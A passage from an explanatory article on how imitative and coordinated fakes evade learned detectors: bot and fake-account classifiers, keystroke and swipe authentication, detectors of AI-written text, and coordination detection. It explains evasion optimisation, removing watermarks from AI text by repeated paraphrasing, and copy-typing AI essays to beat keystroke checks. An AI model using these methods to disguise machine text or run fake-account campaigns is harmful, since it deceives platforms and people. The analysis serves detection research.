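# How coordinated and imitative inputs evade learned detectors: fake-content campaigns and biometric authentication

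## What is a learned detector, and what counts as evading one?

A learned detector is a program that sorts inputs into genuine and fake using patterns found in examples, rather than rules written by a person. Social media companies use learned detectors to check accounts and posts. Banks and phone makers use them for biometric authentication, which means recognising people by a bodily trait, such as a face or fingerprint, or by a habit, such as typing rhythm. Evasion means changing the inputs at the time of use so that the detector labels fakes as genuine, without altering the detector or the data it learned from. An attacker can make each fake resemble a genuine input, or spread an operation over many inputs that each look ordinary.

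### From an account or a password to a label

Botometer, a well-documented example, estimates whether software runs a given Twitter account. Researchers at Indiana University released it in 2014, and *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes its third version. That version uses an account's public data to compute 1,209 features, or measured properties, such as the number of followers, the length of the tweets and the time between posts. Some features target particular tricks. If an account averages one tweet a day over five years but has posted 500 a day for the last two days, its owner is probably deleting old posts.

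The features then go to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the account's features and classifies the account as bot or human. The score is the fraction of trees that classify it as a bot. A researcher who needs a label picks a threshold and counts every account that scores above it as a bot.

The tests in the trees are learned from labelled accounts, in this case 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans. Some of the bots had followed "honeypot" accounts, which posted meaningless text that no human was expected to want. The Indiana group bought another 1,088 from sellers of fake followers. Botometer's labels mark whether an account is automated, not whether it is deceptive. An account that tweets the chimes of Big Ben every hour is therefore a bot even though it deceives no one, while ten false identities that one person runs by hand are not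 bots. A detector of fake accounts follows the same steps but uses different labels.

Newer detectors draw on more evidence. In *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) sort detectors' features into profile details, posted content, private data such as IP addresses, and the account's position in the network of who follows whom. Many recent systems are graph neural networks, which compute their own features from that network. These connections are useful evidence because the owner of a fake account can write any profile but cannot make genuine users accept a friend request.

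A typed password goes through much the same process. Killourhy and Maxion, in *Keystroke Dynamics*, the data page for a paper of 2009, had 51 people type one ten-character password 400 times each over eight sessions. In one recorded attempt the typist held the full-stop key for 149.1 milliseconds and pressed the next key, t, 248.8 milliseconds after letting go, which makes 397.9 milliseconds from one press to the next. Thirty-one such timings describe each attempt. The program builds a model of the user from the first 200 attempts, a step known as enrolment, and gives each later attempt an anomaly score that grows as the timings depart from the model. The best of the fourteen scoring methods that Killourhy and Maxion compared, the scaled Manhattan distance, is a simple sum:

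score = |x₁ − m₁| / a₁ + |x₂ − m₂| / a₂ + … + |x₃₁ − m₃₁| / a₃₁

Here x is a timing in the new attempt, m is the user's average for that timing, and a is the user's typical deviation from that average. A 20-millisecond deviation therefore adds more to the score on a key that the user strikes with consistent timing. The system rejects any attempt whose score exceeds the threshold.

Botometer was trained on both bots and humans, while this password model is trained only on the genuine user's data and treats anything unlike that user as suspect. Other authentication systems train on other people's data as well as the user's. *Sensor-based Continuous Authentication of Smartphones' Users Using Behavioral Biometrics* (2020), a survey of more than 140 methods, explains that many systems score similarity instead of anomaly, so they accept any input that scores above the threshold.

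### Error rates and the threshold

In authentication, the false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts it refuses. Detectors of fake accounts and content are usually measured by their false alarm rate, the share of genuine items they flag as fake. A false alarm is the same mistake as a false reject, and a missed fake is the same as a false accept.

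The scores of genuine and fake inputs overlap, so no threshold eliminates both false accepts and false rejects, and moving it to reduce one increases the other. In *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes*, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2016) measured this trade-off for three systems that recognise a phone's owner from the way they swipe. The table gives each system's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent, and its false accept rate at a stricter setting.

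| System | Equal error rate | False accept rate when the false reject rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Touchalytics | 4% | 0.4% |
| LXG | 9% | 4% |
| SilentSense | 3% | 0.2% |

With Touchalytics, a stricter setting cut false accepts tenfold but raised false rejects fivefold, so the phone rejects its owner in one check out of five. The equal error rate is useful for comparing systems, but few operators would choose the threshold that produces it, and an average hides large differences between people. For example, the best method in Killourhy and Maxion's comparison had a mean equal error rate of 9.6%, with a standard deviation across typists of 6.9 percentage points.

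Researchers who count bots have no agreed threshold either. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026), which used Botometer to identify bots among accounts that endorsed cancer misinformation, cites earlier work with thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on a five-point scale. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of labelling people as bots but increases the risk of missing bots, so the study repeated its calculation at every tenth of a point across that range.

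### Why rare fakes make flags unreliable

Error rates alone do not tell a platform how many of its flags are right. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among all the inputs. Suppose that 10,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and that its detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 2% of genuine accounts. It flags 9,000 fakes. It also flags 2% of the 990,000 genuine accounts, which is 19,800. Of 28,800 flags, about 31% are right. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

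P(fake | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

The same detector looks far better where fakes are more common.

| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% |
| 15% | 135,000 | 17,000 | 89% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

Real base rates are uncertain. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, puts fakes at about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Botometer's designers assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. The bottom row resembles a laboratory test on a balanced data set, and results from such tests are a poor guide to performance on a platform where fakes are scarce. Botometer's third version would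 rank a random bot above a random human about 97% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the accounts it flagged on Twitter would be bots. Yang and colleagues note that the rarer bots are, the higher an account's score must be to be confident that it is a bot.

A researcher needs the base rate to set a sensible threshold, but the obvious way to estimate the base rate, counting flags, already depends on a threshold. In the worked example, that count would give 28,800 fakes, nearly three times the true number. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that picking a threshold amounts to assuming a base rate, so researchers who expect many bots choose a low threshold and then find many bots. Counting unchecked labels works only if the scores of bots and humans hardly overlap, and they overlapped a good deal in the paper's own tests of Botometer.

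This arithmetic limits how strict a platform can be. To make nine in ten flags correct in the 1% case while still catching 9,000 fakes, it would have to cut false alarms from 19,800 to 1,000, a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but also lets more fakes through.

False alarms can harm legitimate users. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged its accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta replied that its newer tools find 10% more violations than human reviewers and err 13% less often. If both figures are accurate, the tools are better detectors than the reviewers,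 because changing the threshold alone would improve one figure and worsen the other.

Meta has also published figures for posts and other content, as distinct from accounts. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced in the third quarter of 2025, and that over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct. A rate of 0.1% would still mean a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the number of false positives, or false alarms, more than doubled in the following quarter.

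This pressure leaves room for evasion. A fake only has to look genuine enough that any threshold that would catch it would also catch more real users than the platform is willing to lose.

### Evasion, poisoning, mimicry and coordination

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by when they happen. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters the inputs to the detector. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model itself, to make the detector faulty. For example, getting a hundred fake accounts past Botometer is evasion, while slipping a hundred fakes labelled "human" into the training data for its next version is poisoning. The same fakes can do both if an operator keeps retraining a detector on inputs it has accepted.

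Mimicry means evading a detector by resembling genuine users, and what the attacker needs to know depends on whom they have to resemble. A phone's swipe check compares each swipe with its owner's, so the attacker has to imitate that person and needs to learn something about them. A fake-account detector compares an account with genuine users in general, so the attacker can imitate any of millions of ordinary users, or a blend of them, for instance by spacing out posts as people do. Some fake accounts steal a particular person's name and photograph, but they still only have to resemble genuine users in general, because this kind of detector does not check whether the account belongs to that person.

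Coordination is the joint direction of many accounts or inputs towards one aim, and it can succeed without imitation. If fifty people are paid to post an agreed message from fifty accounts, the posts are written by humans and appear at human hours. Yang and colleagues noted in 2019 that coordinated accounts may look genuine individually and become conspicuous only when an analyst compares many of them. Comparing them can take a lot of computation, because a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, and in the worst case a method that looks for matching behaviour has to check every pair. Coordination can also leave traces that a single fake would not, such as a shared IP address. Running many accounts therefore helps an operator evade a detector that scores each one separately, but may expose the operator to a detector that scores them together.

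### What the attacker knows

The more attackers know about a detector, the more precisely they can target it. NIST calls an attack black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, white-box if they know everything, including the training data and the model's design, and gray-box if they know something in between. Attackers with no knowledge can only behave as they think a genuine user would. If they know the features, they know what to imitate and what they can ignore. If they also know the type of model and have similar data, they can build a surrogate model and test their attacks on it before trying them on the real detector. Botometer's designers, who wanted the public to use and trust it, published the kinds of features, the model type and the training data.

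An attacker who knows none of a detector's features can still benefit from seeing its output. A label shows only whether an input passed, while a score also shows whether the latest change helped when the input still fails. Botometer returned scores to anyone who asked and handled over a quarter of a million requests a day in 2019, whereas an attacker on a social media platform may learn only whether an account has been removed. NIST regards white-box knowledge as a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

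NIST's categories cover what an attacker knows about the detector, but in authentication, knowledge of the victim can matter just as much. The standard test uses a zero-effort impostor, an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's behaviour and doesn't try to imitate it. Researchers usually simulate this attacker with other users' data. Killourhy and Maxion, for example, scored the first five password entries from each of the other 50 typists against the victim's model. Those typists knew the password, but they had never seen the victim type and had barely practised. The resulting error rate indicates how often a detector would accept a stranger who picks up the device, but gives little idea of how often it would accept a colleague who had watched the owner for a few minutes. When Khan and colleagues tested attackers who had studied their victims, false accepts rose steeply.

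Attackers who use a machine-made or physical imitation can also choose where to deliver it. In a presentation attack, they present a fake or altered biometric, such as a mask or a recording, to the sensor. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera or microphone and feed fake data directly into the system. Many systems add a liveness check, another detector that tests whether the sample comes from a living person present at the sensor.

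## Why can a detector mistake a fake for the real thing?

A detector computes its score from an input's features, which do not record where the input came from. A fake therefore passes whenever its features fall within the range that the detector labels genuine. In the password model of Killourhy and Maxion, an impostor who reproduces the owner's timings gets the owner's score. Botometer would likewise give two accounts with identical features the same score, even if a person ran one and software ran the other.

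An invented example shows how much an attacker can gain by imitating genuine inputs. Suppose a detector gives each input a score and flags everything above 2. Genuine inputs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Crude fakes have the same spread but a mean of 3, so the detector catches 84% of them while flagging 2.3% of genuine inputs. The attacker then makes the fakes more like genuine inputs, which lowers their mean score to 1. The detector still flags 2.3% of genuine inputs, because those have not changed, but it now catches only 16% of the fakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise detection to 69%, but it would also flag 31% of genuine inputs.

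### Searching for an input that passes

Researchers first studied this problem in spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) modelled a spammer who alters messages as little as possible to get past a filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) modelled one who finds a filter's weak points by sending it test messages. This early work dealt mainly with linear detectors, which add up weighted features. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended such attacks to any detector whose score changes smoothly with the features, including neural networks.

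Their attacker starts from a fake that the detector would catch and looks for the changed version that gives the lowest value of this expression:

ĝ(x) − (λ/n) × [k((x − x₁)/h) + k((x − x₂)/h) + … + k((x − xₙ)/h)], subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ D

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x₀ | the features of the original fake |
| x | the features of the changed version |
| ĝ(x) | the attacker's estimate of the detector's score, where a higher score means "more likely fake" |
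| d(x, x₀) | the distance between the changed version and the original |
| D | the largest change the attacker can afford |
| x₁ … xₙ | the features of n genuine inputs that the attacker has collected |
| k | a function that is largest when x matches a genuine input and shrinks as they move apart |
| h | a setting for how quickly k shrinks |
| λ | the weight the attacker gives to resembling genuine inputs |

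An attacker is safer lowering the score as far as possible than stopping just below the threshold, because a small adjustment to the threshold would catch a fake that barely passes. The limit D caps how much the attacker can change, since a spammer, for example, loses the message by altering too many words. The sum in square brackets is large where the attacker's genuine samples cluster and near zero where there are none, so subtracting it favours versions that resemble common genuine inputs. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry component. To find the minimum, their program takes small steps in whichever direction lowers the expression fastest, returns to the limit if a step exceeds it, and stops when further steps bring almost no improvement.

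The mimicry component matters because an attacker without access to the detector can minimise only a surrogate model's estimate of the detector's score. That estimate should be close to the real score where genuine and fake inputs are plentiful, but it is little better than a guess where the surrogate had no examples to learn from. In the running example, an attacker who minimised the score alone might push a fake to −6, a value that genuine inputs almost never reach. The surrogate would rate that fake as extremely genuine, but a real detector that flags anything unusual, as the password model does, would catch it. The mimicry component would keep the fake near 0, where genuine inputs are most common.

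Biggio and colleagues illustrated the effect with a detector that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Their program turned a 3 into an image that the detector labelled 7, though it hardly looked like one. When they added the mimicry component, the detector's score fell more slowly, and the image came to look like a mixture of the two digits.

Their main test, on malicious PDF files, gave a more mixed result. The mimicry component made attacks on a linear detector less successful, because the attacker needed more changes to reach the same score. It was critical against neural networks, whose scores were often so flat that they could not guide the program on their own. The component helped against these networks even when the attacker knew the detector exactly. An imperfect surrogate did surprisingly little harm. Without the mimicry component, an attacker who trained a surrogate on 100 files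 did almost as well as one with full knowledge. The experiments therefore show that the component helps the search cross flat regions, but they give less direct evidence that it makes up for a poor surrogate.

### Turning feature values into a real input

The minimisation produces a list of feature values, and the attacker still has to make a real input that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out what this requires in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, with malicious phone apps as their main case. For many kinds of input, no formula converts feature values back into a working object, and some combinations of values match no possible object.

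An attacker's changes to an input must meet four constraints, which apply to fake accounts as well as to apps. First, the attacker must be able to make the changes. The operator of a fake account can rewrite its profile but not its registration date. Second, the changed input must still do its job, so an account that exists to spread a link has to post the link. Third, the input must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the changes must still work after any processing that comes before the detector, such as image compression.

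Changing one feature often changes others. An operator who buys followers to make an account look popular also changes its position in the network, and the new followers may look fake themselves. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features. If x is the original feature values, δ the change the attacker wants and η the side effects, the detector scores x + δ + η instead of x + δ. The attacker may be unable to calculate η in advance and may have to find it by trial and error.

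Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real input can evade the detector only if some permitted list of feature values would evade it. Even if such a list exists, the attacker may have no way to produce an input with those values. The attacker is certain to succeed if such a list exists and they can set every feature to any permitted value, as with the pixels of a digital image. The paper also notes that a real input can never beat the best result the attacker could get by editing feature values directly, so an experiment that only edits feature values may overstate what an attacker could do in practice. Constraints like these could explain why imitation in the running example moves the fakes from 3 to 1 rather than to 0.

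### The limit on every detector

A designer can respond to better fakes with a better score or a different threshold. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of fake and genuine inputs limits how much any response can achieve. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

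"The detector flags the input" is one such event. Its probability is the detection rate for fakes and the false alarm rate for genuine inputs, so the difference between the two rates cannot exceed the largest difference for any event:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

This limit holds for every detector that works from the same information, at every threshold. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive it from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. They also show that a detector can reach the limit by calculating how probable the input would be under each distribution and picking the more probable source. Real detectors usually fall short because their designers know neither distribution exactly.

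Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the same limit into a bound on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine input. The figure of 97% for Botometer's third version was an AUROC. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The bound comes from adding up the highest detection rate that TV permits at each false alarm rate:

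AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

In the running example, the two limits work out as follows.

| | Crude fakes, N(3,1) | Imitations, N(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Detection minus false alarms at threshold 2 | 82 points | 14 points |
| Largest possible difference | 87 points, at threshold 1.5 | 38 points, at threshold 0.5 |
| Upper bound on AUROC | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Actual AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |

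Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.5 makes the detector perform best in this sense, but few platforms could tolerate 31% false alarms. The target in the earlier base-rate example, 90% detection with about 0.1% false alarms, requires a distance of at least 0.899. Against imitations at a distance of 0.38, no threshold or training method could reach that target unless the detector had more information. Sadasivan and colleagues make the same point about plagiarism checks, where catching 90% of AI-written text with 1% false alarms requires a distance of at least 0.89.

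Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that AI-written text will get harder to detect as language models improve. They assume that better models produce text closer to human writing, which is difficult to test because there are far too many possible passages to compare their probabilities directly. Instead, they sorted words and word fragments into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in human and AI text. The estimated distance between the two shrank from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to the largest. But using only five groups hides most of the differences between texts, so the true distance could be much larger than the estimate and may not follow the same trend.

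Rewriting experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues give more direct evidence that an attacker can make AI text harder to detect. Some developers add a watermark to their model's text, a hidden pattern in word choice that distinguishes it from human writing. When the researchers had another model rewrite watermarked passages several times, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, with the false alarm rate held at 1%. Human raters gave 89% of the rewritten passages high marks for grammar or text quality. These results date from 2023, but *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) still describes detectors that examine only the finished text as unreliable.

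### Judging many inputs together

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the argument is too pessimistic because it assumes a detector judges one sample at a time. Someone checking whether software runs a Twitter account can collect hundreds of its posts. If the distance for a single sample is above zero, the distance between sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow.

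In the running example, suppose the detector averages the scores of n inputs from one source. Random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√n, while fakes still score 1 higher than genuine inputs on average. The detector can therefore lower its threshold to 2/√n without raising the false alarm rate above 2.3%.

| Inputs averaged | Threshold | Imitations caught |
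|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 16% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 99% |

When the detector judges 20 inputs together, it catches a larger share of the imitations than it caught of the crude fakes when judging them one at a time. It needs more inputs as the imitations get better. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the real and fake distributions, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. If the attacker moved the fakes' average from 1 to 0.5, the detector would need 80 inputs to catch 99% of the fakes.

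They tested the idea in 2023 on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, using a simple classifier that counted words. Giving it two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. In the bell-curve example, doubling the evidence would raise an AUROC of 73% only to about 81%. Something other than the number of passages may have contributed, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to other cases. In another test, rewriting the AI text lowered detection by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to classify than short ones.

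Averaging works only if the detector can identify which inputs belong together, such as posts from one account or swipes from one session on a phone. It can't do this when an operator spreads 20 posts over 20 accounts that have no visible connection. If the detector grouped five of those accounts with 15 genuine ones, the group's average score would be only 0.25 above normal, and the chance of flagging it would be 19%. Some detectors search for groups in the network of connections between accounts, but attackers can manipulate those connections too.

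The scores must also be independent. Suppose the scores within each group, genuine or fake, have a correlation of 0.2 because the inputs share a topic or an author's habits. Averaging cannot cancel this shared variation, so the detection rate with 20 imitations would be 52% instead of 99%, and adding more inputs would never raise it above about 59%. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but they assume the samples fall into groups that are independent of one another, such as passages on different topics.

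### When a person types out AI-written text

If the distance is exactly zero, no number of samples helps. Some researchers have proposed using typing rhythm to check whether students wrote their own essays. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (2026) argues that the distance is zero in this case, and that a student can defeat the check with a "copy-type attack", which means asking a language model for an essay and typing it out by hand. The timings then come from a real person's fingers, whoever composed the words.

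The study's main feature is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the times between keystrokes divided by their average. People type irregularly, so their values are higher than those of simple software, which types at a steady pace. Condrey used 13,000 sessions of human typing, which averaged 0.99, and simulated 5,000 sessions of automated typing, which averaged 0.15. A threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups perfectly.

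Condrey tested 2,000 sessions of forged typing, in which software imitated the timing patterns of real people. Five classifiers that used seven timing features labelled at least 99.8% of the sessions human. The figure was this high largely because the classifiers had been trained to distinguish people from steady automated typing, with no forgeries in the training data.

Raising the threshold for the coefficient of variation would catch more forgeries but also reject more people. The table shows the results for the most convincing forgeries, which came from a neural network.

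| Threshold | People rejected | Forgeries that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 5.9% | 74% |
| 0.80 | 16.3% | 59% |
| 0.90 | 32.6% | 44% |

Condrey estimates the total variation distance between people and these forgeries at 0.275 on this one feature. At a threshold of 0.80, the detector catches 41% of forgeries and rejects 16.3% of people, a difference of about 25 points, which is within the estimated limit of 27.5. Other features separated forgeries from people better. The share of long pauses, for example, differed by almost two standard deviations, so a detector trained on forgeries could probably do much better, at least until attackers corrected that flaw.

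For the copy-type attack, Condrey used existing recordings instead of recruiting new participants. The most relevant were 34 sessions from *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (Kundu, Mehta and colleagues, 2024). All 34 passed the 0.269 threshold, as did all 879 sessions in a larger pool of copied typing. This is unsurprising because the threshold separates people from software, and a person typed every session. Whether a detector could tell copied text from composed text depends on how much the two differ, and in the data from Kundu and colleagues they differed by only 0.14 standard deviations on the coefficient of variation. Condrey also cites a difference of 1.28 for short fixed phrases.

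Condrey assumes that the values follow bell curves when calculating the lowest possible error. Under that assumption, the arithmetic from the running example also shows how these differences affect a detector.

| | Difference of 0.14 | Difference of 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Lowest possible error, with equal numbers of each | 47% | 26% |
| Copied sessions caught at 2.3% false alarms | 3% | 24% |
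| Independent sessions needed to catch 99% | about 1,020 | 13 |

A school would need about a thousand essays from each student at the smaller difference and 13 at the larger one, and collecting 13 is demanding but conceivable over a year or two. The estimate of 0.14 is also uncertain, because it rests on only 34 copied and 37 composed sessions. Kundu and colleagues let their students use the web and tools such as ChatGPT in the assisted session, so some answers may mix copied and original writing. A simple classifier that Condrey ran on the same 71 sessions made errors 39% of the time, below the supposed minimum of 47%.

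Condrey's stronger claim is a theorem that, for a fixed text and typist, keystroke timing carries no information about whether the typist composed the text or copied it. The distance would then be zero, and no detector could reduce the error. But the proof assumes that composing and copying produce the same distribution of timings, which almost immediately implies the conclusion. Condrey acknowledges that this assumption is an idealisation, since writers pause to think. The practical case therefore depends on how small the measured differences are, and the error rates of 47% and 26% apply to a single feature in a single session.

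Other evidence suggests that a fuller record of the typing contains more information. Condrey writes that no existing system had been tested against copying, but Kundu and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish free writing from copied or AI-assisted writing. Much of what it learned about copying did not carry over to new people or settings. Accuracy fell from 81% on their own students' data to between 64% and 67% on people who were not in the training data, and to 52%, barely better than chance, in the worst test across data sets.

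Davalos and Zhang cite a 2024 study by Crossley and colleagues that separated composed essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy. The copiers typed in long, unbroken bursts, with short pauses and few revisions. Condrey's theorem doesn't cover revisions, because it assumes that the copier types the same sequence of characters as a genuine writer would, and a writer who deletes half a sentence and starts again produces a different sequence. The copiers in the study also seem not to have been trying to look like writers, so the results resemble those of tests with zero-effort impostors. Davalos and Zhang accept that retyping at a suitable pace would completely evade a detector that relied on timing alone.

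Timing is better at showing whether a person typed at all. *Humanly* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring how people write with AI, reports a test in which an AI agent operated the editor. The system's typing detector caught 85% of the agent's submissions and flagged none of the human ones. A student who copies by hand would pass this kind of check, because a person is typing.

Two months after the January paper, Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposed comparing the timings with the text. Writers tend to pause before difficult passages to work out what to say, whereas someone who copies has less reason to. The correlation between difficulty and pause length was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying, and Condrey states that the earlier zero-information result does not apply to this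 measure. However, these figures come largely from different data sets, so differences between the people and tasks may explain part of the gap. A classifier that combined an approximation of this measure with six timing features reached an AUROC of 0.83 on essays by 4,971 writers, but the attacks tested were pasted text and forged timings, not copying by hand.

A copier could also rehearse the text and pause in the right places. Condrey estimates that preparing this way for a 1,500-word essay would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing it, but did not test the estimate on anyone.

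## How do coordinated accounts get past detectors?

An operator who wants fifty accounts to push one message has to get past several kinds of detector. Content detectors analyze what the accounts post, account detectors examine each account's behavior, and coordination detectors compare accounts. Each kind depends on an assumption about how fakes differ from genuine inputs, and a campaign evades the detector by making that assumption false.

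| Detector | What it examines | What it assumes | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | posts, articles and sometimes the comments under them | fakes read differently from genuine content | varied, fluent wording; planted comments |
| Account | one account's profile, activity and connections | fake accounts behave differently from genuine ones | human-like activity; borrowed reputation |
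| Coordination | similarities between accounts | fake accounts behave alike, while genuine users act independently | reworded posts; staggered or less frequent action |

### Comments that mislead a content detector

A content detector trained on earlier fakes works best against a campaign that repeats itself. Some fake-news detectors also use the comments under an article, because readers' reactions help identify false stories. Attackers who cannot edit the article can therefore try to mislead these detectors by posting comments, which anyone with an account can do.

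In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) trained a program to write comments that resembled real ones, suited the article's headline and pushed the detector's score towards the label the attacker wanted. To make the comments realistic, they trained the program against a second network that learned to tell its comments from real ones. They also trained it to shift the detector's score, using the detector's own scores or, if the attacker had no access to the detector, those of a surrogate model.

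The experiments used about 10,000 news stories and rumours with their Twitter comments. With only a surrogate detector to learn from, the program made five other detectors label stories as real about 90% of the time, counting only stories that had no comments yet and that the detectors would otherwise have classified correctly. Copying a real comment from a related story with the desired label worked 64% to 82% of the time, so much of the program's success came from the detectors' heavy reliance on comments. When a story already had comments, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could still succeed at least 80% of the time by adding two comments for every five already there.

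Le and colleagues then added a filter that removed misspelt and off-topic comments. The filter sharply reduced the success of attacks that altered single words or letters, but MALCOM's comments contained fewer misspellings than real ones and remained the most effective. The spelling check also removed about a third of the real comments. People did little better than the filter, recognising a machine-written comment 61% of the time and picking it out of a pair 54% of the time, though these figures come from only 46 and 120 answers, respectively.

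The detectors were weak to begin with, at 61% to 78% accuracy, and the results date from 2020. Language models now write far more fluently, but fluent text can still be recognisable. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had a language model imitate 100 real channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. A simple classifier that compared sequences of letters separated the imitations from the channels' real posts with an AUROC of 0.96. But the classifier had trained on that model's imitations of those channels, and a platform would rarely have such well-matched examples of a new campaign.

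### Accounts that look genuine one by one

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. The accounts closely resembled real users. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them genuine. The accounts posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and videos, and dozens of people tried to start conversations with them. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted the message within minutes.

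Cresci and colleagues studied these accounts along with two other groups, which promoted a phone app and products on Amazon. When they checked years later, Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each of the three groups. It had suspended 99% of a group of crude bots that posted scam links and 73% of a batch of purchased followers, although it had missed most of another older group. The researchers also paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, with at least three people judging each. The majority verdict was right for 91% of the older bots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the newer bots.

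The researchers also compared detection programs on two test sets, each half bots and half genuine accounts. BotOrNot was an early version of Botometer.

| Method | How it judges accounts | Rome bots caught | Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | one at a time | 21% | 95% |
| Classifier by Yang and others (2013) | one at a time | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering by Miller and others | groups them, mostly by what they write | 36% | 31% |
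| Clustering by Ahmed and Abulaish | groups them by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
| Digital DNA | compares sequences of actions | 97% | 86% |

Digital DNA turns each account's history into a string of letters, with one letter for each type of tweet, and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. Genuine users rarely share long sequences, but the Rome bots did because they all had to retweet the same candidate. The other results show that grouping accounts helps only if the features capture what the accounts do together. The method that relied mostly on text did poorly because the bots wrote much like people.

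The comparison probably makes the group methods look better than they are, because Cresci and colleagues had identified the bots in the same way, by comparing accounts for similar behaviour. They also replaced the clustering step in Ahmed and Abulaish's method after the original version put every account in one cluster. Judging accounts individually did not always fail, since BotOrNot scored 95% on the Amazon bots.

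Researchers moved towards detectors that analyse groups of accounts. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, classified more than 230 detectors and found that new group detectors outnumbered new single-account ones for the first time in 2018. Later versions of Botometer, which scores accounts individually, still missed many coordinated accounts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, checked the bot scores of accounts they had linked to coordinated groups. In two of three cases, most of the accounts had human-like scores.

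### Linking accounts that act alike

Pacheco and colleagues describe a general way to build a coordination detector. They assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so they treat unexpected similarity between accounts as evidence of coordination.

1. The analyst chooses a kind of behaviour to compare, such as which images the accounts post, which tweets they share or when they are active.
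2. A program links each account to the images, tweets or time periods in its history. It can give popular items less weight, because two accounts that mention the same celebrity are not suspicious.
3. The program then links accounts directly to one another, with stronger links between those that have more in common.
4. It discards weak links and looks for groups among the accounts that remain connected.

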